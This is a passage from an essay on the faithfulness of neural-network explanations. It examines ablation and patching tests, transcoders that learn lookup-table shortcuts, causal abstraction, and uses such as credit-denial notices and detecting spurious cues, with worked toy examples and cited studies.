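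Backups, where they exist, also affect tests of internal faithfulness. Zhang and McMillan's pathway test identified channels whose removal damaged the clean prediction, so it could miss a channel that carried the prediction but had a complete backup.

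## Can an internal explanation be shown to match the network's own mechanism?

Researchers who claim to have found a network's mechanism usually support the claim by ablating or replacing part of the network and observing the output. The pathway test for masked images and the experiments on backup heads in GPT-2 both work this way. These are removal tests on hidden units instead of input features, and they have the same difficulties. The experimenter has to choose a stand-in value, the altered network may enter a state that no real input produces, and a part can matter even though removing it changes nothing.

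The measured effect of removing a unit can depend heavily on the value that replaces its activation. In the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate credit routing, the output is 3h₁ + h₂, which is 15 when h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output by 12. If h₁ averages 3 over the data, replacing it with that average lowers the output by only 3.

The same choice affects claims about circuits. To test a circuit, researchers typically ablate everything outside it and check whether it can still do the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways in which such experiments vary and re-examines three published circuits. Two were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely, including the best-known one, which completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Replacing the parts outside that circuit with zeros tests whether it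 can both produce a name and choose the right one. Replacing them with their averages over similar prompts provides the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which. The paper concludes that "the ablation determines the task", and that a set of prompts does not by itself define a correct circuit.

Newer work still relies on outputs. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for network layers, on the image generator FLUX.1 and used them to trace circuits. For a given prompt, their substitute model adds back whatever each transcoder got wrong. This guarantees exactly the original output, so the match can't count as evidence for the circuit. The evidence comes from turning features up or down and having annotators judge the resulting images. In ten experiments, the annotators didn't know which images had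 been altered. Changing features chosen from a circuit corrected the model's habitual colour for an object more often than changing the target feature alone. This is good evidence that the features influence the image, but they could do so by a different route from the one in the circuit diagram.

### A transcoder that memorised one point

Before transcoders, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders, which redescribe the activations at one place in a network. Olah argues that such a description may be unhelpful for understanding the computation but won't misrepresent it. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can predict the output correctly while using a different mechanism from the layer's own.

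Olah's toy example is a layer that computes absolute values with two units per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature for it, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original layer has no such feature and treats p like any other input. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, and this feature lowers the penalty by replacing three others. Olah found that more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made the memorisation more likely.

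Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and the ordinary features for the first three inputs stay off near p. At p, p·x is 3, so the feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three positions. If x₂ falls to 0.5, p·x falls to 2.5 and the feature outputs 0.5 in all three positions, but the correct outputs are 1, 0.5 and 1.

Olah's remedy compares Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the table of slopes that gives how fast each output changes with each input. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, while the memorised feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Training can penalise the difference:

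‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

This removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and describes two limitations. A transcoder could imitate the right slopes using barely active features with large weights. In real networks, several features also share the same units, which blurs the slopes, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

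Another limitation of matching Jacobians is that it tests external faithfulness, for one layer and with very small changes to its input, because Jacobians, like gradient attributions, depend only on the function computed. It worked here because the transcoder had learned the wrong function away from the repeated point. Olah defends the method by arguing that weights contain arbitrary details, such as the order of the units, that Jacobians leave out. That seems reasonable for a single ReLU layer, where there are few other ways to compute the same function. But the salary-first and guarantor-first loan networks take several steps to compute the same function, so matching their overall Jacobians could not tell them apart.

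### Reproducing every layer while skipping a step

Ordinary transcoders replace a network one step at a time, which limits how far their mechanism can diverge from the network's. Each transcoder has to reproduce the true state after its own layer, using a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program.

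Cross-layer transcoders relax the constraint. Their features read the network's state at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This avoids counting a concept repeatedly when several layers build it up together. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that this design can also hide real steps in the network's computation.

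The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four units in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

There are only 16 possible inputs. A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features available per layer reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table. Four activated on the four inputs for which the answer is true, and four activated when one of the XORs was false. An ordinary transcoder trained on the same network learned the second step.

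Changing an intermediate value exposes the error. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both e and g are 1, so i is 1. If we set e to 0, i becomes 0 in the real network. The cross-layer transcoder computes i directly from the four inputs, so it still gives 1.

Its training encourages this shortcut. The sparsity penalty discourages active features, but it adds relatively little when a feature that is already active writes to more layers. In its usual form, the penalty for one feature writing to N layers is about √N times the penalty for writing to one layer, while using a separate feature at each layer makes it about N times as large.

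The researchers found signs of the same tendency in language models. On GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, almost all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the predicted word came from the first two layers.

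The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a passage in a standard software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer circuit suggested pure memorisation. The ordinary transcoders also found general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and turning them down changed the prediction to "selling". These results support the ordinary transcoders' explanation, but nobody knows the correct circuit for Gemma. Lookup tables are also much easier to learn for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

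In an online discussion of the work, a commenter asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the original network gave different outputs. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim than generalisation, because two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, like the two sorting programs.

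The reply is correct about the meaning of internal faithfulness, but the commenter's demand for a consequence is reasonable. The experiment on e fits that meaning and provides a consequence. The wrong explanation gives the right result on all 16 ordinary inputs, but its prediction fails when someone changes an intermediate value. We could distinguish the two multiplication methods in the same way, by changing a partial result and seeing what happens to the answer.

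### Several circuits for one tiny network

The researchers knew which explanation of the hand-built network was right. Without that knowledge, several explanations may pass the same tests, a problem called non-identifiability. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can fit the same network.

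An online series called "Which Circuit is it?" examines the problem in a network trained to compute XOR. The network has two hidden layers of two units each, so a program can check every subcircuit, meaning every choice of units and connections to keep. Several subcircuits gave the right answer for all four inputs, and many were not contained in one another. Choosing the smallest didn't narrow them to one, because some had the same number of connections but different wiring.

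The series then tested the subcircuits on unfamiliar inputs. With noise added, subcircuit 34 agreed with the full network's answers slightly more often than subcircuit 44 did. But on the input (0, 0), the raw output of 44 seemed to follow the network's more closely. Inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10), did not show which was better. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, 44 was more robust to noise than subcircuit 47, but 47 did better on distant inputs. The ranking therefore depended on the test, just as insertion and deletion can rank attributions in opposite orders.

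The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changes the values of hidden units instead. If a changed unit belongs to the subcircuit, the subcircuit's output should change in the same way as the full network's. If the unit is outside the subcircuit, the change should have little effect.

| Unit changed | To a normal value | To an extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 follows the network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
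| Outside the subcircuit | 34 and 44 both pass | Every subcircuit fails |

Subcircuit 34 does slightly better than the other candidates on average. The extreme tests are hard to interpret. Changes inside a subcircuit probably push its units into a flat range where all candidates behave alike. Changes outside it show that the excluded units can affect the output, but perhaps only at values they would never take on a real input, which is the same problem that blacked-out images have.

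The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swaps activations between runs on two different inputs. Several subcircuits get perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, which measure the effect of the subcircuit itself. Two other scores measure the effect of the rest of the network. Completeness falls if the rest can restore the original output without the subcircuit, and independence falls if changing the rest destroys that output. Subcircuit 34 clearly scores highest on both. But the label "34" refers only to a set of units, and different choices of connections among those units all score the same.

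The better tests rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. The post suggests looking at a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tries this on a language model by splitting its weights into simple subcomponents meant to describe its mechanism faithfully. Goodfire acknowledges that more work remains.

The XOR network has four hidden units, and anyone can read its weights and calculate what each unit does. But the tests don't determine which simplified version of the network should count as its mechanism.

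### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction compares a network with a proposed algorithm more formally, by making corresponding changes in both. In the Mary and John task, one proposed algorithm stores a variable that records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and uses it to choose the missing name. To test the algorithm, a researcher runs the network on one sentence and replaces the part of its hidden state that supposedly holds this variable with the corresponding part from another sentence. The network should then choose the same name as the algorithm does after the corresponding replacement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

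The variable may be spread over many units, so the researcher first needs a map φ that converts the hidden state into new coordinates. One group of coordinates represents the variable, and the inverse of φ converts the state back after the replacement. Training adjusts φ until the network's answers match the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

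Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves that task. The theorem requires that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

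Each hidden state identifies its input, so φ can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and write it into the chosen coordinates. When a researcher replaces that value, the inverse map can return a hidden state that leads to the required output. The match is perfect even if the network never computed the variable itself. Two algorithms as different as the salary-first and guarantor-first calculations could therefore both match the same network, provided it meets these conditions.

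Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be learned in practice. In their tests on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, a flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. On a smaller problem, which asks whether two pairs both contain equal inputs or both contain unequal inputs, the most flexible map reached over 80% on an untrained network.

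The theorem does not guarantee that a program can learn the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. In the experiments, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every type of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was not powerful enough for it. So a match is not proof when any map is allowed, but some matches may be harder to find than others.

Linear maps did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. For the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, as we would hope if training had produced the algorithm. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled rule for deciding how complicated a map may be. Researchers had the same disagreement earlier about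 probes, small models trained to read information from hidden states, and never resolved it.

### Dormant pathways

Even a linear replacement can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an illusion in activation patching, the technique of inserting activations from one run into another. A patch along one direction in the hidden state can change the output as expected by activating a dormant pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused.

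A network with three hidden units can illustrate this. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃.

| Unit | Value when x = 1 | Value when x = 5 | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The network's output always equals x, which h₃ carries. Suppose a researcher thinks the direction h₁ + h₂ represents x, because the sum, like x, is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. The patch adds 2 to each unit to raise the sum from 1 to 5, giving h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if x had changed, even though the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is zero on every ordinary input.

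This is pathway rerouting again, caused by changing hidden units instead of masking an image. Makelov and colleagues investigate what further evidence would show that a patched direction is faithful, rather than concluding that patching is useless. In the small example, patching each unit separately would help. Replacing h₁ or h₂ alone with its value from the other run has no effect, while replacing h₃ alone changes the output to 5.

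In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. A search for illusions may therefore, they argue, reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Geiger had helped to develop one of the methods that Makelov and colleagues criticised.

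If the objection is right, we can't reject an explanation just because it is an illusion in this technical sense. But a successful patch still doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is correct. The three-unit example shows that a patch can succeed when the mechanism is wrong, however often that happens in real models.

### Is there only one correct explanation?

Defenders of internal faithfulness can answer that the network has a definite mechanism even if our tests don't identify it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. The original argument is that our best theories must be roughly true, because otherwise their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle.

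Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice. First, networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen, which would be miraculous if their internal representations didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They conclude that a network contains a real explanation of its behaviour, called its ur-explanation. Second, they argue that if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses those activations to represent what the explanation says they do, this success would also be miraculous if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

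The argument gives some reason to believe that a very successful explanation is close to the truth. It gives much weaker support to their further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique, because two explanations could both predict the activations well, and the success of one would not show that the other was wrong. An explanation may also succeed for reasons other than being true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly because it had learned a lookup table, and Sutter's flexible maps succeeded because training had fitted them to the desired answers.

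Ayonrinde and Jaburi can partly reply, because their argument concerns new predictions and requires causal interventions, and the lookup table fails when someone changes e. But they concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may provide far too little evidence of explanatory faithfulness.

Their definition of explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate values to match the network's, therefore needs to be read strictly. The cross-layer transcoder gives the right values for both layers on all 16 inputs, so it fails only if the explanation must also show correctly how each value depends on the previous ones. Matching layer by layer is a useful constraint when each step starts from the network's actual state at that point and the experimenter changes that state as well as observing it.

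Nobody disputes the accuracy of a complete record of the network's calculation on an input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as a formal proof that the input gives that output. But like a full copy of the weights, the record is too long to be a good explanation. To shorten it, someone has to decide which details to leave out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and goals. This makes it harder to claim that there is a unique explanation, because even if there is only one underlying calculation, it could have several good summaries.

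Olah expects mechanistic faithfulness to be a matter of degree. The tolerance in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* makes the degree explicit, but the measured error depends on the test cases. On the 16 real inputs, the cross-layer transcoder has no error. If the test includes states in which someone has changed e, the transcoder's value for i can be wrong by 1. Gauderis and colleagues allow for both kinds of test, and associate the one with changed states with causal faithfulness.

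Among explanations within the tolerance, they prefer the shortest. This helps when one candidate is clearly simpler, but not when subcircuits tie, as they did in the XOR network. Their method also looks for simpler explanations by rewriting a network into different parts that compute the same function. Like canonization, this can change which steps the explanation describes. If the rewriting only has to preserve the function, it could turn the salary-first network into the guarantor-first one. A faithful description of the rewritten network would then give the wrong answer about which feature supplied the approval in the original.

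## Which kind of faithfulness does each use of an explanation need?

Removal tests give conflicting results about input scores, and tests of internal explanations often fail to rule out all but one candidate. A pluralist concludes that neither external nor internal faithfulness is the definition, and asks what a particular explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues take this view of removal tests, where we have to determine what an explanation claims from how it is used.

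We can test the claim "the approval depended on the salary" by removing the salary, but to test "the salary supplied the approval" we have to examine the network's internal computation. Both claims are about outputs, but the same reasoning extends to hidden units. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, take a "strongly pluralist stance" on explanation in general. We can explain a rainbow by deducing it from the laws of optics or by following sunlight through raindrops, and which is better depends on what we want to know.

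| Use | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | These factors were the main reasons for the refusal | The model didn't score a named factor, or an omitted factor mattered more |
| Debugging | The network relies on this cue | Adding the cue to inputs that lack it leaves the predictions unchanged |
| Scientific discovery | The phenomenon works through this feature | Changing the feature in an experiment on the phenomenon has no effect |
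| Unfamiliar inputs | The network will respond in this way to inputs nobody has tried | The network responds differently to such an input |

### Reasons for refusing a loan

The official interpretation of Regulation B, the US rule on credit notices, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule prescribes no single method for choosing the reasons.

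Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

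For notices of a fixed length, this procedure ranks the possible notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. That version replaces the values of random groups of the applicant's factors with the approved profile's values. A notice scores well if the predicted risk falls more when the group contains more of the factors the notice names. The bank's procedure therefore implies an external standard of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of that standard the legal setting supports.

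The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it is meant to help applicants see where they fell short. Both purposes support comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. One of the regulation's example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Wells Fargo's procedure allows this comparison, but the researchers' illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

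The difference can change the stated reason. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $10,000 of income and one for each year of credit history, and requires nine points. An applicant with $30,000 of income and two years of credit history scores five points.

| Reference profile | Points lost on income | Points lost on credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: $40,000, 5 years | 1 | 3 | Credit history |
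| Comfortably approved: $90,000, 7 years | 6 | 5 | Income |

The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
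|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. But ranking factors by their individual effects fails in other cases, such as when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to justify it, and they don't offer a replacement.

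The notice doesn't need internal faithfulness, because a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. The words "actually considered or scored" might suggest otherwise, since a network that multiplies one bad factor by zero whenever another is present has hardly scored the first. The notice's other purpose, deterring discrimination, does give examiners a reason to look inside the network. A lender could alter its model to show no discrimination on artificial test records, and inspecting the system is the surest way to detect this.

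### Finding a cue the network should ignore

An output test is enough to confirm that a network relies on a suspected cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used one to establish the truth before they tested any explanations. They trained networks on images in which an irrelevant cue went with one class, such as a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty. They then added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to that class:

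Spurious score = P( prediction becomes the cue's class after adding the cue )

A network counted as reliant if this score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Adding a cue also avoids a problem with removing one, which is that a second cue could keep the prediction unchanged.

The experiments covered hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays, measured by SSIM, the visual similarity score also used in the randomisation tests. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

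| Method | Reliant network, similarity to the ideal map | Normal network, similarity to the same map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The second column should be high and the third low. All four methods found the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also had the worst false alarm rate. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

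A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may have only images without it. For three of the methods, the reliant and normal networks gave fairly different maps on such images, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible cues, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, against 4 for people who saw only predictions, so they were somewhat more cautious but did not reject it. The SmoothGrad median was the same with a warning. Only people who used a concept-activation method and had received the warning rejected the network, with a median of 2.

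Concept activation uses the network's hidden layers to measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined. It produced fewer false alarms than the attributions and detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them. But it missed the blur, and testing other concepts didn't reveal a cue that nobody had defined. Users therefore still needed to know what to look for, even with a method that looks inside the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, concludes that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

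In debugging, a developer can best use an attribution to form suspicions about which cues the network relies on, then check those suspicions by testing its outputs. Internal faithfulness matters more if the developer plans to remove a cue by editing the network's weights, because the edit has to reach every pathway that carries the cue.

### Learning about the world from a network

Scientists also train networks on data from nature and treat the explanations as evidence about nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step fails however good the network and the explanation are. It relies on a chain of two approximations:

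phenomenon ← network ← explanation

We measure reliability by comparing the network's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon works, so a faithful explanation of a reliable network can't establish how the phenomenon works.

Their first example is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the letters marking the left or right side of the body. The maps were right that the networks used these markers. When researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks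 lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish markers from signs of disease, so researchers had to know where the images came from to recognize the problem.

Suppose sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital we can test. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on signs of disease will then make the same predictions for every available patient, so collecting more patients of the same kind can't distinguish the two networks. A sick patient lying in a healthy patient's position would distinguish them, but someone has to arrange that case or create it by editing an image, which takes prior knowledge of what disease looks like.

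The last case has no misleading cue. Even so, a network could match the phenomenon on every possible input and still work differently inside, just as two functionally equivalent networks can differ inside.

Internal faithfulness does not close this gap. According to Oh and Jin, a circuit gives us more information than an attribution does, but that information is about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its representations matched nothing in the world. The posture network's representations do match something in the world, namely posture, but the network hasn't detected the disease.

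Scientists could build causal assumptions into the network so that it has to share the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the scientists' assumptions, not from the trained network.

They accept a more modest use, in which scientists draw a hypothesis from a faithful explanation and check it against existing theory or by experiment. Internal faithfulness has some advantage here, because an account of the hidden layers may suggest an intermediate step for a biologist to look for, while an attribution can suggest only which variables matter. In either case, only evidence about the phenomenon can confirm the hypothesis.

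### Inputs nobody has tried

The best practical argument for internal faithfulness is that a mechanism applies to new inputs, while test results apply only to the inputs someone tested. The earlier network with two hidden units shows why:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), f = 3h₁ + h₂

Someone who has tried only inputs that leave both units on will conclude that the output is 5x₁ + 5x₂. For the input (0, 10), that rule predicts 50, but the network gives 60 because h₂ is off. Anyone who knows what the two units do can work out the 60 without running the network.

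The claim is still about outputs, though, and a complete description of the function would support it equally well. The mechanism's advantage is that a few units determine the output for infinitely many inputs. This matters when there are too many inputs to run or when they don't exist yet, but not when we can run the network on the new input.

An internal explanation must also be correct outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. The cross-layer transcoder that had learned a lookup table matched both layers on every ordinary input but failed when someone changed a hidden value. An incomplete account of the mechanism may be no more reliable than output tests for predicting what a network does on new inputs.

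Evidence about how a network's output depends on its input can also help predict its behavior on new data. In the chest X-ray case, swapping parts of images showed that the networks depended on side markers. Together with knowledge of where the images came from, this was enough to expect problems at other hospitals, without knowing which hidden units detected the markers.

### Keeping to claims that a query can check

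*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) argues more strictly that an explanation should assert only what survives a direct test on the model. Its system, FAX, uses a language model to draft an explanation of another model's decision. FAX splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and rerunning the model being explained. If the draft says that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron and check whether the agent acts differently. It drops or rewrites refuted claims, and omits or hedges those that the tests leave undecided.

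They tested FAX on three agents trained to play Crafter, an open-world game. One sought diamonds, another collected items and the third avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, the language model that FAX uses also wrote five predictions of what the agent would do in edited situations, and they ran the agent to check them.

| Method | Share of predictions correct |
|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 |
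| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 |
| FAX with general reflection in place of claim testing | 0.18 |
| Language model with no explanation tools | 0.14 |

Testing claims clearly helped, but rewriting alone did not. These results are also some evidence that external tests can support predictions about untried inputs, although more than half the predictions were wrong. Each explanation was tested on different predictions, so one that made only simple claims could have had an easier test.

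Predicting a classifier's behaviour well doesn't always require a faithful explanation. On familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model with no tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The language model could often guess the behaviour from general knowledge of the subject.

Kim and colleagues warn that "verified" does not mean correct everywhere, and that their method needs access to the model and an input that someone can edit. Backups are also a problem, because FAX can treat a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged. When an applicant in the salary-first network also has a guarantor, this rule would reject the true claim that the salary produced the approval. The rule is sound for claims that a decision depends on a feature, and a system that follows it should word its claims that way. But a developer who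 needs to know which route produced the decision could not learn it from this rule.

### Useful falsehoods

Another response is that an explanation can be false about how a network works and still help people understand the network. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends this view against critics who call explanations from simpler substitute models mere rationalisations. The critics point out that the substitute computes a different function from the network and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent understanding.

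The comparison is with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, yet people who learn it understand gases better than before. LIME similarly treats a network as if it were a linear formula near one input. Fleisher identifies three benefits that suggest a falsehood is a useful idealisation:

- It makes the model simple enough to understand.
- It shows which features make no important difference, by setting their influence to zero.
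- It focuses attention on the pattern that people care about, such as the effect of a small rise in income on a loan decision.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that a distortion needs more than this to succeed. In 2021 a Dutch health institute simplified its model of nitrogen pollution by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. The assumption made the calculations easier but shifted too much of the blame from roads to farms, and the institute later dropped it.

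Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference. Physicists can check this for the ideal gas law by adding terms for the interactions between molecules and showing that these interactions hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods often fail this standard.

Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. An explanation based on changing one factor at a time gives each an attribution of zero, although together they account for the whole penalty. Unlike the zero in the gas law example, these zeros mislead the reader about factors that make a difference.

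The idealisation view therefore gives a good reason to tolerate internal unfaithfulness, but not external unfaithfulness about the features that matter to the reader. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare now, because methods disagree and people can manipulate them. Fleisher also sets a limit for loans, where the reason an applicant receives must be what really drove the decision.

### How much faithfulness is enough?

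Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness graded instead of judged yes or no, and they suggest two ways to measure it. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. The other is by input, so that users would know which explanations to trust even if the method often fails on other inputs.

Grading faithfulness by degree fits well with pluralism, because the tolerance for error can differ by use. A developer looking for suspicious cues can accept false alarms if an output test will follow. A loan applicant receives only one notice, so a method with a low average error can still be completely wrong for that person. For unfamiliar inputs, the largest likely error may matter more than the average error.

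Even when faithfulness is graded, we still have to choose which claim to make. A mask produced by EQO can score well on insertion and poorly on preserving the original pathway, and averaging the two scores would hide the difference. When a use requires both kinds of faithfulness, a high score on one doesn't make up for a low score on the other.

### Who chooses the test?

If several standards are legitimate, a company can choose one that its explanations meet. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that ambiguity gives providers enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest. A provider doesn't need to design a model to fool a particular method, because it can choose the method, its settings and often the reference data, and can influence the exact shape of the model's decision boundary.

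In the credit example, a lender whose notice gives two reasons would list high utilisation if it ranked features by individual effects, but not if it used Shapley values. A lender that suspected errors in its utilisation data could therefore leave utilisation off the notice by choosing Shapley values, and defend them as a fair way to divide joint effects.

Requiring a single definition of faithfulness would not remove this freedom. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so even an official method would need a baseline and a rule for sharing credit. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Shanklin and colleagues also want providers to justify the choices by the setting. On this view, the use of an explanation determines which claim about it has to be true, and that claim can turn out to be false, so pluralism doesn't let a provider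 choose whichever claim is convenient.

Schuster and Boge add two requirements that limit the choice further. Methods with the same goal should agree, which makes it harder to pick an outlier. Each method should also explain similar models alike and different models differently. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. The second requirement depends on what counts as similar. The salary-first and guarantor-first networks must get the same explanation if similarity means similar outputs, but they can get different ones if it includes the wiring.

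The reply to the objection is convincing when the setting determines the choice, as it does for the reference profile in a credit notice, but it is weaker when the choice is open, because a lender can report its method honestly and still have picked the one that suits it. To prevent this, someone other than the lender, such as a regulator, would have to specify the claim and the test in advance and give examiners enough access to repeat the test. Regulation B lets the lender choose the method, so when factors act together, that choice can still determine which reasons an applicant sees.
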